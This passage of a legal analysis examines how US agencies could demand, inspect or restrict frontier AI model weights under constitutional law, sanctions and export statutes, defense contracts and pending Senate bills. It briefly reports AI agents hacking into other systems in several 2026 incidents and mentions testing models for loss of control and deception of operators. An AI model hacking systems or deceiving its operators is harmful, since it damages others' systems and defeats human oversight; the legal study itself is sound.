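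The government would answer that it was restricting what the weights do. If a court accepted that, the ban would face only intermediate scrutiny, and preventing attacks on hospitals or power stations is plainly an important interest. If the court applied strict scrutiny instead, officials could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which upheld a ban on training listed terrorist groups even in peaceful dispute resolution. The Court did not require proof that either of the two groups in the case was about to attack the United States. A ban on publishing any model above a certain size would be harder to defend, because many such models might be harmless.

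The speech claim is weaker when a developer wants to send weights privately to one foreign customer, because the developer is not addressing the public. In *United States v. Alavi* (2008), an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software argued that code is speech, but a federal trial court refused to dismiss the charges.

When the government cuts off access to a hosted model, as in June 2026, users may have a stronger First Amendment claim than the developer. The Supreme Court has recognised a right to receive information, including foreign propaganda sent by post. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), from the technology policy group TechFreedom, defends protection for what models produce. But it acknowledges that a trial court refused to dismiss on First Amendment grounds a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, and that the case settled before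 an appeals court could consider it.

### Compelling a confidential handover

A subpoena for weights does not stop a developer from publishing them, or from saying anything else. Courts usually enforce subpoenas even for material that is clearly expressive. The publishers in *Oklahoma Press* invoked freedom of the press without success. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court required reporters to testify before grand juries about what confidential sources had told or shown them. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), it rejected the university's claim that academic freedom protected confidential reviews of a professor's work, and enforced the demand for them.

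These decisions share the idea that a general duty to give evidence does not violate the First Amendment merely because the evidence contains speech. A court can still refuse to enforce a demand made in bad faith, such as one meant to punish a developer for criticising the president.

The Privacy Protection Act of 1980 further limits search warrants. Congress passed it after *Zurcher*, in which the Supreme Court allowed police to search a student newspaper. The Act generally makes officers use a subpoena for material that someone holds in order to publish it in a newspaper, book, broadcast or similar form of public communication. A developer about to release an open-weight model might argue that the Act protects its weights, but a developer that keeps its weights private does not hold them in order to publish them.

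A demand for a confidential copy also differs from a duty to make public statements. One claim in xAI's suit against California is that the state's training-data law compels speech by requiring developers to publish a summary in their own words. The judge found in March that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on free speech, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). A developer that gives an existing file to an agency in confidence makes no public statement, so its claim would be weaker than xAI's.

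The main exception to the usual rule on subpoenas protects freedom of association. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California requirement that charities give the state the names of their major donors each year. The state had promised to keep the names confidential, but donors who feared exposure might still have stopped giving. Under the test, known as exacting scrutiny, a disclosure demand must be substantially related to a sufficiently important government interest and narrowly tailored to it. California failed the test because it collected names from tens of thousands of charities and rarely used them to investigate fraud.

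The Court strengthened this protection in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* in April 2026. Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues explain in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) that a subpoena for donors' details injured the charity as soon as the state issued it, because it would deter donors. The charity could therefore sue in federal court without waiting for a state court to order compliance, according to Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026). The Court did not decide whether the subpoena was valid.

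A developer would struggle to show that these cases apply to a demand for weights. The weights do not list its supporters, and few people would stop working with a developer merely because an agency had a copy of its model. The argument would be stronger if a political group had fine-tuned a model on its members' messages and the model could reproduce them, because an agency that obtained it might learn who the members were and what they had written.

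If a court applied exacting scrutiny, the developer's best argument would be that the demand is not narrowly tailored. A rule requiring every developer to deposit every new model would resemble California's annual demand, especially if the agency stored most of the files without testing them. A subpoena for one model in a particular investigation would be much easier to defend, because the Court faulted California for not relying on targeted demands of that kind. The developer could still argue that officials might test the model on the developer's premises, since exacting scrutiny requires the government to consider narrower methods, though not to use the least restrictive one. A record of leaks at the agency would also help the developer, as it helped the foundation, which had found nearly 2,000 confidential donor forms on the state's website.

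### Compelling a change to the model

An order to retrain a model, which the Pentagon may have been considering in February 2026, would raise a different objection, that the First Amendment usually bars the government from making people express things they do not believe. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not require a web designer to create wedding sites for same-sex couples, because she would have to produce custom expression she objected to.

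The developer could make this argument even if weights are not speech. To retrain a model, engineers may have to write new examples of good answers and rewrite the document setting out the model's values. People write and read these texts, so the usual reasons for denying protection to weights do not apply to them. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that regulating the contents of such documents raises First Amendment problems. Apple raised a similar objection in one of its iPhone disputes with the FBI, but the FBI dropped its request before the court ruled.

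The government could argue that it wants a working tool and does not care what the developer believes. It would rely on *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that effectively required law schools to give military recruiters the same access as other employers. The Court held that the law regulated conduct, and thought students would not mistake the recruiters' views for the school's. Similarly, few people would mistake a military model's answers for its developer's opinions. However, the law in *FAIR* did not require schools to change what they taught.

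The result may depend on what change the government orders. If the order made a model answer questions about targeting that it now refuses, a court could view this as a change to the model's function, though the developer would argue that the refusal expressed the company's moral position. A court would almost certainly strike down an order that made the model praise the administration.

An agency could avoid most of this dispute by obtaining the weights and retraining its own copy, because the developer's staff would not have to write anything. The compelled-speech objection would also be weak against an order that only removed limits on use from a contract, because such an order would not change the model's training.

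### Informational materials and the Berman Amendment

Congress has also protected expression in IEEPA, the sanctions statute. The Berman Amendment of 1988 bars the president from using IEEPA to restrict, directly or indirectly, imports or exports of "informational materials", such as publications, films, photographs and CD-ROMs. In 1994 Congress clarified that this protection applies regardless of format or means of transmission.

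A developer would say that a weights file is information in digital form. The government would reply that people read, watch or listen to everything on the Berman Amendment's list, which they don't do with weights. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), the Third Circuit upheld the conviction of a chemical engineer who had marketed software to Iranian companies. It accepted the Treasury's rule that the amendment protects only materials that already exist in full when the parties make their deal. Weights would meet that condition only if training had finished by then.

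The Treasury's Iran sanctions rules also deny the exemption to exports of software subject to the EAR, so under those rules a developer would prefer to call its weights information or technology. A court might now defer less to the rules, because the *Amirnazmi* court deferred to the Treasury under a doctrine that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024.

A model's answers look more like the listed materials, since they are usually text or pictures. In 2020 two federal trial courts blocked IEEPA restrictions on TikTok, partly because the restrictions would have indirectly stopped users from exchanging videos. But an answer does not yet exist when the customer sends the prompt, so the Treasury could argue that its rule excludes answers.

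The Berman Amendment limits only the powers that IEEPA grants, so it does not directly bind BIS when the agency acts under the export-control statute. The essay in the Harvard Law Review therefore describes it as a limit that the EAR lack. But a developer can argue that the limit applies indirectly, because section 4813(b) of Title 50, part of the export-control statute, bars BIS from using that statute to control items that IEEPA's exemptions put out of reach. If weights or answers are informational materials, BIS may face much the same limit. Legion LegalTech's suit over the June order ended before a judge decided whether they are.

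BIS could reply that weights are not informational materials. It could also cite the Berman Amendment's exception for exports controlled on national security grounds. That exception refers to an older export statute that Congress has mostly repealed, so the developer would dispute whether it covers BIS's current controls.

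## When several categories apply to the same weights

Suppose a developer has trained a new model at its own expense but has not released it. It keeps the two-terabyte checkpoint on its own servers in Virginia and an encrypted backup with a cloud host that does not have the key. The developer sells hosted access to an earlier model, which it also fine-tuned for the army under a defense contract containing the deferred-ordering clause. On 7 December 2026 the Pentagon asks for a copy of the new checkpoint to run on its own servers for everyday work. The developer declines, and nobody suspects it of a crime.

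### How the Pentagon's lawyers might choose a category

The army's lawyers would probably start with the contract, because the deferred-ordering clause needs no new legal authority and requires the army to pay only for converting and delivering a file. But the clause covers only what the developer first created under the contract. The army could order the fine-tuned version of the earlier model, or at least the adapter. To get the new checkpoint, it would have to show that the contract work had produced it. For example, the developer's engineers might have written test questions for the army and later used them to train the new model. The developer would answer that the army may have the questions, which were written under the contract, but that it built the model with $1 billion of its own money.

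Next, the lawyers might call the checkpoint a record. Without a suspected crime, they cannot use a grand jury or a warrant. BIS can demand information only to enforce export controls. That leaves section 705 of the DPA. If the president delegated the power to the Pentagon, it could open a study of how well American models meet defense needs and ask to examine this one. The developer would have trouble refusing an examination, but it could offer to run the tests on its own machines. It could also point out that the Pentagon, in its original letter, asked for a model to use and did not mention a study.

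Getting the weights from the cloud host may be no easier, even though the host has less to lose. The Stored Communications Act probably treats the backup as the developer's contents, and the Pentagon has no grounds for a warrant. If the Pentagon served the host with a subpoena instead, it would have to notify the developer and would still need the key to the encrypted file it received.

The lawyers could then treat the checkpoint as a product and place a rated order under Title I of the DPA. The developer would reject the order, arguing that it has never supplied this file to anyone. It could add that it does not yet offer the new model even as a service, so the Pentagon may claim priority only for the earlier one. Commerce could direct the developer to accept anyway. A court would then have to decide whether the president can compel a company to supply something it does not sell, and the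 developer has the somewhat stronger argument. A supplier normally has at least 10 working days to answer a rated order, and Title I is due to expire on 11 December, so the two sides might also dispute whether the order remained in force after that date.

Seizure would be even harder. Under section 3816, the president must first place a valid order for the armed forces, and may take over a facility only if it fails to fill that order. If a judge accepted that a data centre was such a facility, officials might be able to run the checkpoint there, but the host would keep the backup. IEEPA, the sanctions statute, requires a foreign interest in the property, and this developer has only a few foreign shareholders.

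If the lawyers cannot get a copy, they can still ask BIS to stop the developer from sending the file abroad. BIS could do this with an is-informed letter, which would take effect as soon as the developer received it. The letter would hurt this developer less than the June letter hurt Anthropic, because the checkpoint is not on sale, so the developer would lose no customers. But foreign engineers would need a licence to work on the file, which might delay the release by months. The Pentagon could offer to have the letter withdrawn in exchange for a copy.

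### The likely results

The Pentagon would probably be able to inspect the weights, and BIS could restrict transfers to foreigners almost immediately. The Pentagon probably could not force the developer to hand over a copy for everyday use, and it has almost no chance of getting custody of the weights without a new statute. The table gives the likely result if the government, or in some rows the developer, persuades a court that the checkpoint belongs in a given category.

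| Category | Copy | Inspection | Custody | Transfer ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored record | Possible for a real inquiry, unlikely for everyday use | Likely, probably on the developer's premises | No | No |
| Trade secret | Gives no power to demand one, but limits disclosure | Supports strict conditions | No | No |
| Property | Requires a statute, and probably payment if officials use the model | Section 705 covers it | Very unlikely, and the government would almost certainly have to pay | Possible under IEEPA if a foreigner has an interest in the weights |
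| Product or service | Doubtful, even if Commerce directs the developer to accept | Title I is a poor fit | No | No |
| Software or data under the contract | No, because the developer did not create it under the contract | Only if the contract provides for it | No | Only if the contract restricts the file |
| Export-controlled technology | Only for an enforcement investigation | The same | Possible after a suspected violation | Yes, for transfers abroad or to foreign staff |
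| Military or nuclear secret | Possible for a nuclear inquiry, if weights count as documents | Possible in an investigation | No | Yes, but a general model is hard to fit into the category |
| Speech | Weak objection | Weak objection | Weak objection | Good objection to a ban on publication, weaker for a private transfer |

The Pentagon would get a copy it could plainly use for everyday work only if the weights were classified as a product, and that classification depends on the most doubtful reading of a statute. A copy obtained through an investigation would be tied to the investigation's purpose. If the Pentagon ran that copy for its analysts, the developer could seek compensation for a taking. The government's earlier attempt to buy the same file under Title I would be unusually good evidence for that claim, because it implies that the file has a price.

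### Arguments that help in one dispute and hurt in another

The developer's lawyers have to consider all the categories at once. If BIS tries to cut off foreign customers of the earlier model, the developer will say that it sells a service and that only text leaves Virginia. That is probably its best answer to BIS, but it also means conceding that the hosted model fits the word "services" in Title I, so the Pentagon can claim priority over other customers. For most developers the concession is worthwhile. Priority access takes up some computing capacity, but the same argument helps protect the weights, since a company that sells only a service has never supplied them.

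Claiming trade secrecy could make it harder for a developer to argue that section 705 doesn't cover its weights. The federal definition of a trade secret covers "information", so the developer has to say that its weights are information. Section 705 also lets the president obtain "information". After telling one judge that the checkpoint is secret technical information, the developer would find it awkward to tell another that it is only the working part of a machine. It should probably claim the secrecy anyway, because the machine argument is unlikely to defeat the demand, while the secrecy claim supports confidential treatment and a claim for compensation.

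The developer also has conflicting interests in whether its weights count as software. Under the defense contract clauses, it would prefer its privately funded weights to be software rather than technical data, because the government's standard licence is then much narrower. But under the Berman Amendment, it would prefer them to be informational materials, which the Treasury's Iran rules distinguish from software.

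Publishing the weights would be the developer's most drastic way to change their legal category. It would probably take them outside the EAR, though not necessarily outside the State Department's munitions rules. It would also end their trade secret protection and most of any claim for compensation. Even if publication freed the developer from the transfer ban, the Pentagon could then download the weights like anyone else.

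The government's classification can also work against it. If BIS classifies the checkpoint as controlled technology, it can stop the developer from sharing the file but gains no right to a copy. The controls would also apply to any copy the Pentagon obtained, so a contractor with foreign engineers might need a licence to work on it. A developer could also quote the government's warnings about the model when asking a judge to require strict security for the Pentagon's servers.

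The government's arguments about hosted access, by contrast, can be quite consistent. BIS would say that a foreign customer who uses the model receives technology, and the Pentagon would say that the developer already supplies the model to every customer. Both arguments treat access as delivery of the model itself. But BIS's argument would conflict with its years of advice to cloud companies that remote use was not an export.

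### Whether courts hold either side to a category

The categories mostly don't conflict, because the statutes define their terms differently. A party can often say without contradiction that weights are technology under one statute and a product under another. Even the same word can have different meanings. In *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy* (2007), the Supreme Court allowed regulators to read "modification" differently in two parts of the Clean Air Act. Federal procedure also lets a party plead inconsistent claims in the alternative, so the developer may argue in a single lawsuit that its weights are not materials and that, if they are, the government must pay for them.

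The main exception is judicial estoppel, which stops a party that won one case with an argument from taking the opposite position in another. In *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001), New Hampshire had agreed to a court-approved boundary in the middle of a river's main channel, and later claimed everything up to the Maine shore. The Supreme Court held it to its earlier position. The Court considered whether the two positions clearly conflicted, whether a court had accepted the first, and whether the change would give the party an unfair advantage.

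The developer might defeat a copyright suit by proving that its weights contain no recoverable trace of the plaintiffs' books. Judicial estoppel could then prevent it from telling another court that the weights are protected speech because they preserve those books. Some courts apply judicial estoppel only to statements of fact, but a claim about what a file contains is a statement of fact. An argument that weights are "services" under the DPA is mostly a claim about law, so estoppel would be harder to apply. If no court had accepted that argument, estoppel would not apply at all.

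Statements outside court matter too, though usually only as evidence. If the developer told investors that losing control of its weights would destroy most of its value, the government could use that to dispute a later claim that copying was harmless, and the developer could use it to support a claim for compensation. A restrictive notice on a file delivered under a defense contract has more direct effects, because the contract attaches consequences to it.

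Courts are more reluctant to hold the government to its past statements. In *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984), the Supreme Court refused to let a health-care provider keep Medicare money it had received after relying on bad advice from a company acting for the government. The Court left open whether estoppel might ever apply to the government. In *United States v. Mendoza* (1984), it held that the government may lose an issue to one opponent and argue it again against another. So if one developer persuaded an appeals court that its weights were not "materials", the government could still argue in another part of the country that a second developer's weights were.

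Commerce's old listing of weights as technology would not bind the Pentagon in a dispute over Title I. A judge might still treat the listing as evidence that officials once thought weights were information and not goods.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Congress could avoid much of this by naming weights in a law that lets the government demand them. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed this on 29 September 2025 in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Their bill would create a testing programme in the Energy Department and require developers to provide, on request, "materials and information necessary to carry out the program". These may include "model weights or other adjustable parameters", along with the code, the training data and details of the architecture.

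Under that wording, it would not matter in the invented case whether the checkpoint was a record, a product or software, and "other adjustable parameters" would cover an adapter as well. The verb "provide" suggests handing over a copy more than allowing a test on the developer's premises. A developer could still argue that a copy was not "necessary" if the department could run the same tests on the developer's servers.

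The bill covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold BIS used in its 2025 export listing. Unlike that listing, it has no exception for open weights, and it counts releasing an open-source system as deployment. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. Until then, a developer that trained an equally capable model with 9 × 10^25 operations would have no obligations to the department under the bill.

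The threshold could also exclude some checkpoints from a single training run. If the hypothetical developer used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model, a checkpoint saved a third of the way through would have taken about 6.7 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. The department would probably ask for that checkpoint anyway, as information about the finished system.

A developer that refused a request, or deployed a system without complying, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum. The duty to provide weights does not depend on release and applies to anyone who produces or owns a covered system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", including someone who takes steps to start a training run. The hypothetical developer plans to sell its new model, so the department could request the checkpoint now. A company that kept a model entirely for its own research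 might argue that the model was not for use in commerce, but courts usually read that phrase broadly.

The Pentagon would still not get what it wanted, because the programme tests models for dangers such as loss of control, deception of their operators and use by foreign adversaries. Its activities don't include running a model for military analysts. The bill doesn't specify whether the Energy Department may pass a copy to another agency. It also directs the department to develop policy options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". These would only be proposals, so Congress would have to pass another law before anyone could take custody of a model.

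The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. In September 2026, after AI agents had hacked into other systems in several incidents, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the November elections.

### Later bills

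Senator Marsha Blackburn's 2026 draft, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence* Act, is much broader than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, but the section headings in its title on advanced AI closely follow that bill's, including "Obligation to participate; enforcement and penalties". Another title, the TRAIN Act, contains a section headed "Subpoena for copies or records relating to artificial intelligence models". The TRAIN Act is meant to help copyright owners learn whether developers trained on their works, not to let an agency collect models.

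Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, took a different approach in July 2026. His *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would require a company to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 days before introducing it into commerce. The access would include the "model's weights, configuration files, runtimes, or software libraries necessary to operate" it.

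"Access" is less definite than "provide". A developer could argue that it satisfies the bill by letting NSA staff run the model on an isolated server at the developer's offices. The NSA would reply that the bill names the weights and everything needed to run them, which would be pointless if the developer ran the model. The law firm King & Spalding seems to expect a handover, since its *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) advises developers to prepare for the "secure transfer of sensitive model assets".

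Warner's bill covers any model that performs well, or could do so after modification, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. A new board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop the tests. Because the bill has no computing threshold, it would cover an efficiently trained model that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill missed, but developers would find it harder to know in advance whether they were covered.

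Timing matters more in the hypothetical case because the duty begins 21 days before a model enters commerce. A developer that has set no release date has no duty to the NSA yet, and one that uses its strongest model only inside the company might never have one. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is much stronger on this point.

If the developer released the model, the NSA would use it for testing. The agency would run a test-bed that other federal agencies could pay to use, and where operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure could see how new models affected their systems. The Pentagon's analysts might be able to try the model there, but not put it into daily use. The test-bed would also expose an unreleased product to outside companies. The bill limits what researchers may publish where necessary to protect proprietary information.

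A company that broke the access rule would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, a tenth of the minimum in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The attorney general would first have to give it seven days to withdraw the model and grant access. King & Spalding notes that the developer would not need approval to release a model or have to fix the problems that testing found, and that the bill does not explain what happens if the NSA fails to finish within 21 days. Oddly, the fine also runs for each day the model is available without the NSA's voluntary security guidance, so a developer that gave access late might keep owing money until the agency finished the guidance.

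The bill went to the Commerce Committee on 21 July, according to Policy Soup's *S. 5061 (119th) Legislative Design*. On 1 October, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a Republican objection had since blocked it in the Senate.

Other federal proposals deal with weights or models without clearly creating a power to collect the file:

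- The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026) defines unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident". It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).
- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains.
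- A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would make the Pentagon's largest AI contractors report how they protect weights from theft. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) puts the contract threshold at $100 million.

Senate leaders also discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof of reasonable precautions and send auditors to test their products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). That would be an inspection power. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

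Bills that have not become law will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, with a 56–44 majority in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would still need at least four Republican votes, possibly including Hawley's, to reach the 60 that most Senate legislation requires. They would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and Trump suggested in September that existing law was sufficient.

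### Limits that would still apply

A statute that named model weights would settle whether an agency could demand them, but the Constitution would still limit how the agency made the demand and what it did next.

A developer facing daily fines could argue that it must have a chance to contest a request before it is fined for refusing. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because an owner who refused could be arrested without first getting a neutral review of the demand. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill provides no such review. A developer that refused a request, fought it in court for 30 days and lost might owe at least $30 million. A judge could solve this problem by suspending the fines during the case, or Congress could add a sentence to the bill.

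Neither bill's access provision provides for payment. If officials tested a copy in confidence and then deleted it, they would probably owe little or nothing. If they kept it for everyday use, the developer could cite *Horne* and *Valancourt*, since both involved demands for property backed by fines. The government would answer, as in *Monsanto*, that the developer gets permission to deploy its model in return. That answer is weak for an unreleased checkpoint under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, because the developer must provide the weights even if it isn't seeking to deploy anything.

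The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no confidentiality clause for company secrets and no rule on returning or deleting weights, even after the programme ends in seven years. The Trade Secrets Act would still forbid most disclosures by federal employees, but an agency could keep a growing store of frontier models unless Congress ordered otherwise. A free-speech challenge to the handover would probably fail. A developer that wanted to publish its weights would have a better case against the bill's ban on deployment.
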